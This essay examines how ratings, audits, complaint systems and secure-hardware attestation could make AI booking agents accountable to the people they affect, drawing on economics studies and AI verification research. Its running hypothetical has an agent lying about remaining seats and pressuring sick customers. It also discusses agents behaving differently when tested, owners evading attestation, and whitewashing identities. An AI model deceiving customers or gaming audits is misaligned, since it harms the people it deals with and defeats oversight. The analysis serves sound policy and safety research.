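Lenders pay credit bureaus for reports on borrowers, and a bureau that overstated borrowers' reliability would lose lenders as customers. A company that wants to borrow from investors by issuing bonds, however, chooses and pays the agency that rates how likely it is to repay.

In 2011 the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn published a study of how increased competition affected credit ratings. Standard & Poor's and Moody's had long dominated the business, but from the mid-1990s a third agency, Fitch, won a much larger share, and more in some industries than in others. Where Fitch grew most, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became worse at predicting defaults and matched the bonds' market prices less closely. Becker and Milbourn interpret this to mean that an agency protects its reputation for accuracy because it expects to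 profit from it later, and that competition reduces those future profits.

The ombudsman who certifies ticket agencies might face the same pressure. If the agencies paid for their certificates and could choose among several ombudsmen, the one who upheld the fewest complaints would attract the most business. Auditors whom developers pay to test their AI agents have a similar conflict of interest. The judge at the medieval fair and the modern credit bureau avoid much of this conflict by charging the party who relies on the record, who here would be A.

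### What would make a complaint count?

Credit files affect borrowers because each entry is tied to a legal name that is hard to abandon, and because lenders lose money if they ignore the files. Borrowers' right to dispute entries makes this influence easier to accept, since a bureau's mistakes would otherwise be very hard to escape.

In 2017, a lack of identifying details led American credit bureaus to remove civil court judgments and many tax debts from their files. After an agreement with state attorneys general, the bureaus had started to require details such as a date of birth, and most court records didn't include enough of them to show reliably whom the judgment concerned. A judgment won by a cheated customer or an unpaid builder therefore disappeared from the other party's credit file. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* estimates that people whose files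 lost such a record had 6% higher card limits a year later. The complaint about B would also need a firm link to the ticket agency, which the company's LEI code could provide if the Agent Name Service made that field compulsory.

A also has to lose something by ignoring the complaint, which could happen if complaints raised B's price. Suppose the law required the company that processes B's payments to refund customers B had misled, even when it couldn't recover the money from the ticket agency. The payment company would then have the same reason to study complaints that a bank has to study defaults. If it charged B an extra £15 a ticket to cover the risk, and B passed this on, the £188 seat would cost £203. A would then book with C at £200, even if it hadn't read about the elderly woman.

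## What do marketplace ratings show?

Online marketplaces get their entries from customers, who rate a seller after each purchase, rather than from lenders, as credit bureaus do. A marketplace would therefore at least give the elderly woman somewhere to report B. Ratings have helped strangers trade since the 1990s, and there is good evidence that buyers pay attention to them. But marketplaces usually accept ratings only from the buyer and seller, and even they often hold back criticism.

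### Selling postcards under eight names

Sellers with good ratings often also write better descriptions and answer questions faster, so it is hard to tell how much the rating itself is worth. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment that avoided this problem. John Swanson, a postcard dealer who co-wrote the paper, had positive ratings from more than 2,000 buyers and one negative rating. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots of old postcards. In each pair, one lot was randomly assigned to be sold under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names with no ratings. He gave every buyer the same service.

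Swanson sold 63% of the lots under his usual name and 56% under the new ones. Allowing for unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more for lots sold under his usual name, though the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 18%. On a £188 ticket, 8.1% is about £15. B would collect this premium because it has thousands of successful bookings.

The researchers then gave three of the new names one or two negative ratings, with comments that the goods did not match the description. In 35 more pairs of lots, these ratings made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay. Buyers probably should have offered less, because in eBay data from 1999, sellers with a short record and one earlier neutral or negative rating received another in 2.5% of sales, compared with 0.71% for those with a clean record.

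Buyers may not have seen the complaints. At the time, eBay showed only a net score beside each item, and a buyer had to open the seller's profile to read the comments. Resnick and colleagues cite a study in which the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

### When eBay protected its critics

Until May 2008, eBay sellers could respond to a buyer's negative rating by giving the buyer one too. eBay said that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did, and that buyers had become afraid to be honest. It then allowed sellers to give buyers only positive ratings.

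*Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) tracked about 15,000 eBay users to see whether sellers behaved better after the change. The ordinary ratings could not measure this, because buyers were now freer to complain. The study instead used the separate star ratings that eBay had added a year earlier for such things as shipping speed and accurate descriptions. eBay published these only as averages, so sellers could not tell who had given them, and buyers had no reason to fear retaliation before or after the change. A rise in these ratings should therefore mean better service.

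Sellers' star ratings rose significantly, and sellers did not leave eBay at a higher rate. Klein and colleagues conclude that careless sellers mostly improved because they lost less by improving than by leaving. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) also found that the market improved, but they attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to poor sellers leaving or losing market share. Part of the disagreement may come from sellers who stayed but sold less, since a count of departures misses them. Under either explanation, buyers benefited when complaining became safer.

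### How nearly everyone gets five stars

Another way to prevent retaliation is to hide both ratings until each side has submitted one or the deadline has passed. Laboratory experiments in *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found that changes of this kind led to more accurate ratings, more trust and more efficient trade. Airbnb adopted simultaneous ratings in 2014. An experiment by Andrey Fradkin and colleagues, cited in *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020), found that the change reduced the percentage of five-star ratings by only 1.2%.

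Buyers are also less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one, according to *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024). On eBay the median seller has 100% positive ratings, and even a seller at the tenth percentile has 98.2%. In 2015 the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, so that a sale with no rating lowers the seller's score. When eBay's search results favoured sellers who scored well on this measure, shoppers were more likely to return and buy again.

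Ratings can also become more generous over time. Filippas and colleagues studied an online labour market where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming. The share of jobs that earned five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Some of the work may have improved, but the researchers attribute more than half of the rise in average scores to employers lowering their standards. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

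Fear of a bad rating in return cannot explain this, because the site revealed both ratings at the same time. The site also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor other employers would see. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave that worker at least four stars publicly.

After ten months, the site began to show future employers an average of each worker's private ratings. It released them in batches, so workers still could not tell who had given which rating. The private scores started rising immediately, although the written comments hardly changed. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that many did not want to damage someone's prospects. This reluctance also raises ratings, which makes employers more reluctant still. Once nearly everyone has five stars, a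 four-star rating can keep a worker from getting the next job, so kind employers stop giving it.

Asking better questions may slow rating inflation. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) tested new questions in an online labour market and found no overall inflation in 90 days. But clients who gave many ratings became more generous, perhaps by a full point after 100 ratings.

A marketplace may have a motive to keep its ratings lenient even if no seller bribes it. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform that chooses how accurate to make its rating system. Buyers and good sellers benefit from accuracy, but the platform has to pay for it. Other research has found that inflated ratings increase sales.

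### Bought praise and rejected guests

Some sellers pay for their ratings. In 2022 the marketing researchers Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio published a study of private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Typically, a shopper bought the product, posted a five-star review and then got the money back from the seller. Because the purchase was real, a rule that only customers may post reviews does not prevent this. The products' ratings and sales rose for a while. After the sellers stopped paying, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that many of the products were poor. The ticket agency could similarly refund a few cheap fares in return for praise. (In an agent registry it might not even need real customers, since one owner can run many agents.)

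Prejudice is a different problem, which ratings can reduce or worsen. In an experiment published in 2017, Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent booking requests to about 6,400 Airbnb hosts from invented guests without reviews. Hosts accepted about 50% of the requests when the guest had a name typical of white Americans and 42% when the name was typical of black Americans. In a later experiment by Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang, the gap largely disappeared when guests had one positive review. A good record can therefore protect people from prejudice, but they can't earn one until somebody accepts them.

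Airbnb's ratings could not show that these hosts were turning guests away, because a guest can rate a host only after a stay.

### Noise next door

A could easily avoid some of the human failings in these studies. It could rate every seller it used, apply the same standard each time and feel no guilt about a bad score. But if B delivered A's ticket, an honest rating from A would still be five stars.

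Ratings can serve buyers and sellers well without accounting for harm to anyone else. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) found that most sellers in an online drug market scored between 4.90 and 5.00, partly because poorly rated sellers tended to leave. A buyer had reason to mark down a dealer for a missing parcel, but not for harm the drugs did to the buyer's family or neighbours.

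Home-sharing is an ordinary legal business, but its ratings have the same gap. On Airbnb, guests and hosts rate each other. If a guest holds a party until four in the morning and cleans up afterwards, both may get five stars, but the downstairs neighbours who were kept awake cannot rate either of them.

*The Tragedy of Your Upstairs Neighbors* (Filippas and Horton, 2018) models an apartment building in which each tenant decides whether to host paying guests. Let *p* be what a tenant earns from hosting, *c* the tenant's own costs, *n* the number of other tenants, and *e* the cost of the noise and nuisance to each of them. Hosting is worthwhile for the tenants as a group only if *p* ≥ *c* + *n* × *e*, but the tenant will host whenever *p* ≥ *c*.

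Suppose a tenant earns £3,000 a year from guests and has £1,000 in costs, and each of 20 neighbours would pay £150 to be rid of the guests' noise. The tenant gains £2,000 while the neighbours lose £3,000. The neighbours could in principle pay the tenant to stop, but somebody would have to collect the money and work out who was making the noise. Filippas and Horton add that such payments would encourage people to threaten noise to be paid for silence.

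They would let the owner of each building decide whether to allow hosting. Tenants who wanted to host would move to buildings that allowed it, and those who wanted quiet would move to the others. In a building that allowed hosting, the tenant in the example would gain £2,000 but suffer £3,000 of noise from 20 other hosts, so he or she would do better to move to a quiet one. Only people who gained more from hosting than they lost from noise would still host. Owners would not need to be kind or know much about noise, because tenants would choose their own buildings.

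City governments do worse in this model. Like the rating system, they leave out a group. They consider only residents, because residents vote and visitors don't, so they allow too little hosting.

The evidence for the model is indirect. It predicts that owners cannot charge more rent just by choosing one policy over the other. Filippas and Horton had no data on home-sharing policies, so they looked at subletting in 21,262 New York rental listings. Rents were about 10% higher where the listing allowed subletting, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for the apartments' other features. The model also assumes that nuisance stays inside the building. A five-star average would not reveal nuisance beyond the building either, but *In Search of Peace and Quiet* argues that short-term rentals can make a whole neighbourhood less pleasant and may even lower house prices there.

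In a market for booking agents, the equivalent of the building owner would be a company that loses business when anyone on its site is harmed, even someone who took no part in the deal. A marketplace used by both the traveller and the elderly woman might be such a company. But the woman did not know that B had lied to her, so unlike a tenant who can hear the neighbours and move out, she would not have known to leave.

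### Airbnb opens a complaints desk

Airbnb eventually gave neighbours a way to complain. *Partiers Beware* (Brueck, 2016) reported the plan in March 2016, and the online form opened at the end of May. Neighbours could report noise, parking, misuse of shared space or suspected crime, anonymously if they wished, according to Engadget's *Airbnb allows neighbors to tattle on noisy guests* (2016). The Next Web reported that Airbnb would match the address to a listing and contact the host. The company promised to follow up within five days, and its co-founder Nathan Blecharczyk said it would act against hosts if necessary, according to Money.

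These complaints went to Airbnb and the host and did not become ratings, so a traveller choosing a flat would still see only earlier guests' reviews.

The form did not solve the problem by itself. On Halloween in 2019, more than three years after the form opened, gunmen killed five people at a party in an Airbnb rental in Orinda, California. Airbnb then announced a ban on "party houses". That December it also banned parties open to anyone and large parties in apartment buildings. Fortune (2019) reported that the company was still looking for offending homes in Los Angeles, Miami Beach, London and Montreal.

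In August 2020, during the pandemic, Airbnb temporarily banned all parties and limited gatherings to 16 people. It suspended about 6,600 people in 2021 for breaking the ban and made the ban permanent in 2022. By then, reports of parties had fallen by 44%, according to company figures quoted by NPR (2022). The ban probably explains part of the drop, but bars and clubs were also reopening, and their closure had helped drive parties into rented homes.

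Airbnb received party reports for fewer than about 6 in every 10,000 American stays in 2025, according to its *Rolling out our anti-party system for Memorial Day weekend*. It now also has a phone line for neighbours, and its *Building trust* promises to investigate each disturbance and reply to the person who reported it. But the 2025 figure leaves out unreported parties and the less dramatic disturbances that make up most nuisance. Stacy Slater, who lives among rentals in northern Michigan, complained to Michigan Public (2022) about traffic, limousines and noise while she was trying to work. Ray Draeger, who owns rentals nearby, said that Airbnb could ban a guest or pay some money to the host or the guest, but that neither would satisfy the neighbourhood.

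Letting outsiders complain can also cause harm. When the form opened, The Daily Dot pointed to Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, where reports of "suspicious" people had often turned into racial profiling. If a host had accepted the guests in Edelman's experiment, they might have faced such complaints.

### Counting the people B cheats

If only agents can rate B, it can have a perfect score while its human customers lose money. The simplest remedy is to let those customers rate it too, but they may do so before they lose any money. The elderly woman might have given B five stars on the day, grateful to have got what she thought was the last seat, and then lost her £310 some weeks later. The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied closes its ratings after 14 days, which could easily have been too early for her. A marketplace would have to ask customers for another rating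 after the date of travel, or whenever someone cancelled.

Her rating would also barely change B's average. Suppose B sold 10,000 tickets and misled 20 people, who each gave it one star while everyone else gave it five. Its average would be 4.992, which most sites would round to 5.0. A separate count of complaints would avoid this problem, but it would still miss customers who never found out about the empty seats.

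Letting anyone complain would include more of the people B harms. The woman's daughter could complain if she had paid for the ticket, and so could a stranger whose personal details B had sold. Until February 2000, eBay let any user rate any other, even if they had never traded. After disputes about unfair ratings, it limited ratings to the buyer and seller in a sale. Sites that still let anyone post have to deal with sabotage. Filippas and colleagues cite research finding that restaurants on Yelp use fake reviews to harm competitors as well as to praise themselves.

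Airbnb reduces this danger by examining neighbours' complaints itself and keeping them out of the ratings. This takes staff time. If the agents' marketplace did the same, someone would have to check what B had told the woman, and A would see her complaint only if the marketplace chose to publish it.

A marketplace can also punish B regardless of its score, as Airbnb does when it suspends a five-star guest for holding a party. If the marketplace upheld the woman's complaint, it could suspend B, and A would have to book elsewhere. Unlike the other two remedies, this does not depend on A caring about her or on the traveller agreeing to spend an extra £12. It still needs complaints from people like her, because a marketplace that relied on agents' ratings would have no reason to investigate B.

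Whether a marketplace would use this power is less certain. Filippas and Horton argue that home-sharing sites have strong incentives to reduce nuisance, because they take a percentage of every booking and less nuisance would mean more hosting. In their model, this is true when building owners or cities decide whether to allow hosting, since both would allow more if it caused less nuisance. But when tenants decide, the amount of hosting does not depend on the nuisance to neighbours, so the site earns the same however much nuisance hosting causes. A marketplace for booking agents would be in the same position if the people its sellers cheated rarely noticed or had nowhere else to go.

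How much a marketplace loses by being strict also depends on the seller. If B's customers would book with C on the same site instead, the marketplace would still collect its commission and lose little by suspending B. If B were its largest seller and could take those customers to a rival marketplace, it would have a much stronger incentive to overlook the elderly woman's complaint.

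## Can anyone verify how an agent treats humans?

Even a marketplace willing to suspend its largest seller would need evidence of what B had done. It could examine the program B runs, test how B behaves, or look at records of how B treated real customers. Secure hardware can provide fairly strong evidence of which program B runs, but B could run the program its owner declared and still lie to people. Tests and records reveal more about how B behaves, though their value depends heavily on who runs the tests, who keeps the records, and who pays for them.

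### What secure hardware can prove

Attestation relies on an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that should keep out even the computer's owner. When a program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. A can compare this hash with the hash of the published program and check the signature with the hardware maker's public key. If both match, A knows which program is running without trusting the ticket agency, though it must still trust the hardware maker.

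Much of an AI system's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that ties a test result to the exact weights tested. The AI company loads its encrypted model into an enclave, and an auditor loads an encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material, so the company cannot train the model on the questions. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a log.

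When a customer later uses the model, a new enclave hashes the weights again and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. This catches an owner who swaps in another model after the audit. Each answer comes with a signature that covers the model, the question, the answer and the score. With it, the elderly woman could prove that the audited model had told her only one seat remained. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that users could take such proof to a regulator to show that an audit missed something.

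The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, on ordinary processors. Generating 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip without an enclave. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues think that graphics chips with their own secure mode could reduce the difference in cost to about five times.

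Other researchers are working on ways to verify agents that use different hardware or rent their models. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, which lets enclaves on Intel and AMD chips verify each other, and SVIP, a method for showing that a particular model produced an output.

None of this shows how a model will behave. Nobody can tell from a hash whether a model will lie to an anxious customer, and at present nobody can reliably tell from the weights either. The ticket agency also gives B written instructions. If the hash doesn't cover them, the agency can tell B to push non-refundable fares without changing the hash.

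### Attesting a safeguard

A matching hash is more informative when the program is simple enough for people to read. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that places a public filter, called a guardrail, around a private agent inside an enclave. Every message to and from the agent passes through the filter. Each reply comes with a signed hash of the message and the reply, so the customer can confirm that the filter was running while the developer keeps the agent secret.

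If the filter blocked any claim about remaining seats that didn't match the airline's count, B could not have told the woman that one seat remained when there were forty. The filter could also begin every conversation with a notice that B is an AI. But the signature would not prove more than that the filter ran. B could still say that seats like these tend to sell quickly, which the airline's count wouldn't contradict.

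A would also receive signatures only for its own conversation with B. The ticket agency could run the filter for travel agents but offer the public an unfiltered copy of B, and A would not detect this. To prevent this, the woman's phone or browser would have to check the signatures and warn her if they were missing.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system designed to attest the conduct of agents on supercomputers directly. It checks an agent's observed actions against limits derived from the job the agent has permission to do. A booking agent's limits might include never charging more than the price it quoted. It would be much harder to write a limit that separates ordinary sales talk from bullying.

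Attestation also fails if someone extracts the signing key from the hardware. In autumn 2025, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail that does this. SecurityWeek reports that it works against Intel and AMD enclaves and can also defeat the secure mode of Nvidia's graphics chips. The equipment is cheap, but an attacker needs physical access to the machine and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system. A ticket agency that ran B on its own server would have both. A should therefore put more trust in an attestation from a large cloud company's data centre, where the agency can't touch the hardware.

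### What a test certificate can claim

A test certificate can show at most that a particular version of an agent got a particular score on a particular test. Chan and colleagues recommend that certificates include only claims that current science can support. They doubt that science can yet put a useful limit on the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule. They also note that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated as it continues to operate.

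A single run of a test can make an agent look more dependable than it is. Suppose B has a 95% chance of behaving well each time an auditor runs a scenario. One run through 100 scenarios would give it a score of about 95. If the auditor ran each scenario five times and counted only those in which B behaved well every time, the score would be about 77. A certificate should therefore state how many times the auditor ran each scenario.

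Rare misconduct takes a lot of testing to find. In one test, Schnabl and colleagues measured how often a compressed model produced toxic replies. The same model scored 1.7%, 2.0% and 2.4% in three set-ups with 500 prompts each, and the researchers attributed the differences to chance. Suppose B misleads 20 of every 10,000 customers. An auditor who posed as 500 customers would have a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 1,500 conversations to have a 95% chance of catching B at least once.

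Those figures hold only if the auditor's invented customers resemble the real ones. If B pressures only people who mention an operation, an auditor could run 1,500 conversations with imaginary business travellers and never see the pressure. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test.

### Who can complain

Records of real sales make invented customers unnecessary. B's logs contain every conversation, but the ticket agency keeps them and could delete the embarrassing ones unless it had already published their fingerprints. Complaints come from people the agency doesn't control. One tool Chan and colleagues propose is incident reporting, which would let both humans and other agents file reports.

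If B signed its messages, a marketplace could require each complainant to produce a signed conversation. C could not forge one. C could send someone to buy a ticket and complain, but the conversation would show what B had said. This rule would exclude a stranger whose personal details B had sold, because the stranger would have no conversation to produce. Someone would have to investigate that complaint.

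Investigators need a way to discourage false complaints. Ye and Steinhardt's best design did this by tracking each reporter's reliability, which works for agents that file many reports, but a person who complains only once has no track record. The marketplace could ask for a deposit instead, but a deposit would probably deter the elderly woman more than it deterred C.

Some victims never learn that they were harmed. B might charge a customer £20 extra because her messages suggested she was desperate, or pass her medical details to an insurer. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect future agents to remember their users for long periods and adapt to them, and warn that AI could manipulate individuals on a larger scale. If an agent gradually talks someone into a decision, she may well believe it was her own idea and so not complain.

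### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong sites

Companies have long sold certificates stating that a business treats the public well. TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for its privacy seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared sites with the seal to others among roughly half a million popular websites. He judged their conduct using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware.

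By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, so untrustworthy sites could get the seal too, and they had good reason to want it. A competing seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, though that is too few sites to be sure its members were better than average. The closer checks were slow, and BBBOnLine later stopped accepting new applicants.

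TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This objection has some force, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But many visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general decency. People could make the same mistake with an AI agent's certificate that covered only AI disclosure.

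Complaints did little to correct the problem. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe answered that complaints had led it to expel one member, Gratis Internet, though Edelman notes that TRUSTe had cleared the same company in 2004.

In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out reviews in most cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

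### Changing who pays the auditor

TRUSTe's members paid its fees, which created the same conflict of interest that affects credit ratings. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much difference an auditor's incentives can make. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

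*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state regulator. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

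Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke and dust. The engineers' checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from having more honest auditors.

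The plants then cut their emissions by 28%, according to a summary of the experiment by Duflo and colleagues, and the state adopted the new system in January 2015. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closure, for them. The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most.

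A marketplace could likewise assign auditors to booking agents at random, pay the auditors from a levy on all sellers, and have a second auditor recheck some of their work. The second auditor could read the signed transcript of B's conversation with the elderly woman, but could not repeat the conversation.

Random checks would also catch lies that customers never discover. Suppose auditors compared one in five of B's conversations with the airline's seat counts, and every lie they found went on B's record. If B's owner gains £40 from each pressured sale, the practice stops being profitable once each recorded case costs B more than £200 in business. The figure was £320 in the earlier example, which relied on someone noticing each case. But auditors would read many private conversations, including the one about the woman's operation.

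### Clothing brands and their factories

Labour audits in the clothing industry are an even closer precedent for the choice A faces. A clothing brand buys from a factory, and the people it wants to protect are the factory's workers, who have no part in the sale. The brand sends auditors to check things like hours, wages and fire exits, and can stop buying if the factory fails.

Factory auditors often get bad information. Researchers at Cornell University examined 40,458 audits from 13 countries and found that about 45% relied on falsified or unreliable information (*Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, The Conversation). Those audits reported shorter working hours and better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones.

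*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing firm. It compared audits of the same factory over time, so differences between factories could not explain the results. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations when the brand paid, and 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid. They also reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had inspected the factory before. Auditors with more training found more violations.

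These differences are modest, but auditors can miss fatal problems. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids. The campaign group Partners for Dignity & Rights warns in *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025) that new laws, including a European Union directive, may still give private labour audits an official role.

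Audits can still improve how factories treat workers if factories that fail them lose business. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, Amengual and Distelhorst (2020) studied more than 1,000 factories that supplied the clothing company Gap between 2010 and 2019. They compared factories that narrowly failed an audit with factories that narrowly passed, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

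Until mid-2016, Gap mainly gave failing factories advice and support, and a failing grade had almost no effect on how they did later. Gap then began to warn failing factories that they could lose its business, and dropped more of those that kept failing. Under this policy, a failing grade improved later compliance by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, and reduced the chance of failing again by 22 percentage points. Inspection data from a separate international programme supported the result, so the factories had not simply become better at fooling Gap's auditors.

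This is some of the best evidence that buyers can protect people outside a deal by threatening to take their business elsewhere. But Gap is a huge customer, and activists and the press may blame it for abuses in its suppliers' factories. A single travel agent accounts for much less of B's income than Gap does of a supplier's, and few people would blame A or the traveller for what B did to the elderly woman.

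### Which norms can anyone check?

Some human-protective norms are ready for certification, while others leave evidence only after a person has dealt with the agent, if at all.

| Norm | Best available check | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that it is an AI | An attested filter that adds the notice | Before a deal |
| Stop when an authorised person says so | A test, plus attestation that the same version is running | Before a deal |
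| Honour refunds | Payment records | Afterwards |
| Make no false claims about facts that others record | Signed conversations compared with, for example, seat counts | Afterwards; earlier if a filter can check the claim |
| Delete medical details after use | None that covers every copy | Neither |
| Do not pressure people with true statements | None that settles a single case | Neither |

Secure hardware can help with part of the norm on medical details. Schnabl and colleagues designed their enclaves to start each session with empty memory and no permanent storage. If B ran entirely inside such an enclave, and its published program sent nothing elsewhere, A could be fairly confident that B had kept no copy of the details. But a booking agent has to send some information to the airline. If the woman needed a wheelchair after her operation, the airline would have a record of that which B's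 enclave could not delete.

An auditor can rarely tell from a single transcript whether B pressed someone too hard with true statements, but an auditor with access to thousands of sales could look for a pattern. Suppose that, among customers who asked for a fare they could cancel, those who mentioned an illness ended up with non-refundable tickets twice as often as the rest. The auditor would then have a good reason to inspect the instructions the ticket agency gave B, although the pattern would not prove that B had mistreated any one of those customers.

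## Can a reputation bind an agent that can be copied or replaced?

Suppose an auditor inspects B's instructions, finds an order to push non-refundable fares on sick customers, and puts the finding on B's record. The ticket agency could retire B the same day and offer an identical agent under a new name. Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. An owner can also mount a Sybil attack, which means creating many false identities to gain influence, for example by having them praise one another. People do both too, but a person may have to forge papers and move to a new town to get a new identity, while copying an agent takes almost no money or effort.

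### Newcomers pay for whitewashers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a market in which many players meet at random, stay for a limited time, can change their names freely and occasionally make mistakes. If established players treat newcomers as well as they treat each other, a cheat loses nothing by changing its name. To deter cheating, established players have to treat each newcomer badly until it has a record. A player that changes its name would go through this again, so it has a reason to protect the name it already has.

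This arrangement also penalizes honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation. Their result depends on players occasionally making mistakes. If nobody ever did, players could welcome every stranger and threaten to stop cooperating after a single act of cheating. When players do make mistakes, one would soon trigger that threat and end cooperation across the market.

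A could charge dues by booking with an unknown seller only if it is £12 cheaper than an established one. If a new seller needs 500 bookings to become established, it pays £6,000 in dues. The ticket agency would still whitewash B if it could make more than that by cheating, and an honest new agency would have to pay the same £6,000.

Friedman and Resnick also suggest avoiding the dues by giving people free names that they cannot replace. An authority would issue each applicant one name per market, and standard cryptography could keep the authority from learning which name belonged to whom. A stranger would then really be new, so A could safely treat it well. But the authority would have to make sure that nobody got two names in the same market.

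### Why a better formula is not enough

The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks can be ruled out only under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination (*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, 2026).

Computers on a network see only one another's messages, so it is hard to tell whether two names belong to different participants. They could set every participant a puzzle that takes one computer a minute to solve, but an owner with a hundred computers would pass as a hundred participants. A single computer could also solve the puzzles one after another under different names, unless everyone had to solve them at the same moment. Existing members could vouch for new ones, but some existing members may be fakes.

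A system might instead admit the fakes but calculate reputations in a way that makes the fakes useless. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric formula can do this, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. A symmetric formula uses only the pattern of ratings and ignores who the participants are. Suppose C is the best-rated seller in a market of 1,000 agents. The ticket agency could create 1,000 fake agents that rate each other in the same pattern, with a copy of B in C's position. The formula would then give B's copy the same score as C.

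Some asymmetric formulas do resist fakes by starting from a participant the user already trusts. If A counts only ratings from agents its owner knows, and from agents those agents trust, the 1,000 fakes have no influence until someone in that circle trusts one of them. But B's reputation then depends on who is asking, and an honest newcomer that nobody knows has no reputation.

### When a good name makes cheating pay

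Even an agent with only one name may gain by ruining its reputation. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent whose reputation consists of its average score and the depth of the record behind it. Both attract business. In each period, the agent can either work honestly for a fee or keep some of the money customers have entrusted to it and start again from a poor position. A better reputation therefore increases both the income the agent would lose by cheating and the amount it could take.

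In their standard example, the fee is 6% of the business and a cheat can take 70%. If the agent values each period's income at 90% of the one before, the fees on a steady £1 of business per period are worth 60p in total. That is less than the 70p it could take by cheating, so a better reputation, which brings more business, makes cheating more tempting. If the agent values each period's income at 95% of the one before, the fees are worth £1.20 and a better reputation makes it more honest. This comparison is exact only if reputations hardly change from one period to the next. An owner who is short of cash or about to close down puts less value on future income, so its agent may pose the greatest risk when it is most trusted.

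A simpler version shows what it would take to deter the ticket agency. Suppose the agency earns £10,000 a month under the name B, and values each month's income at 95% of the previous month's. It could make £60,000 once by secretly selling its customers' medical details. If the sale came out, it would abandon B and build up a new name.

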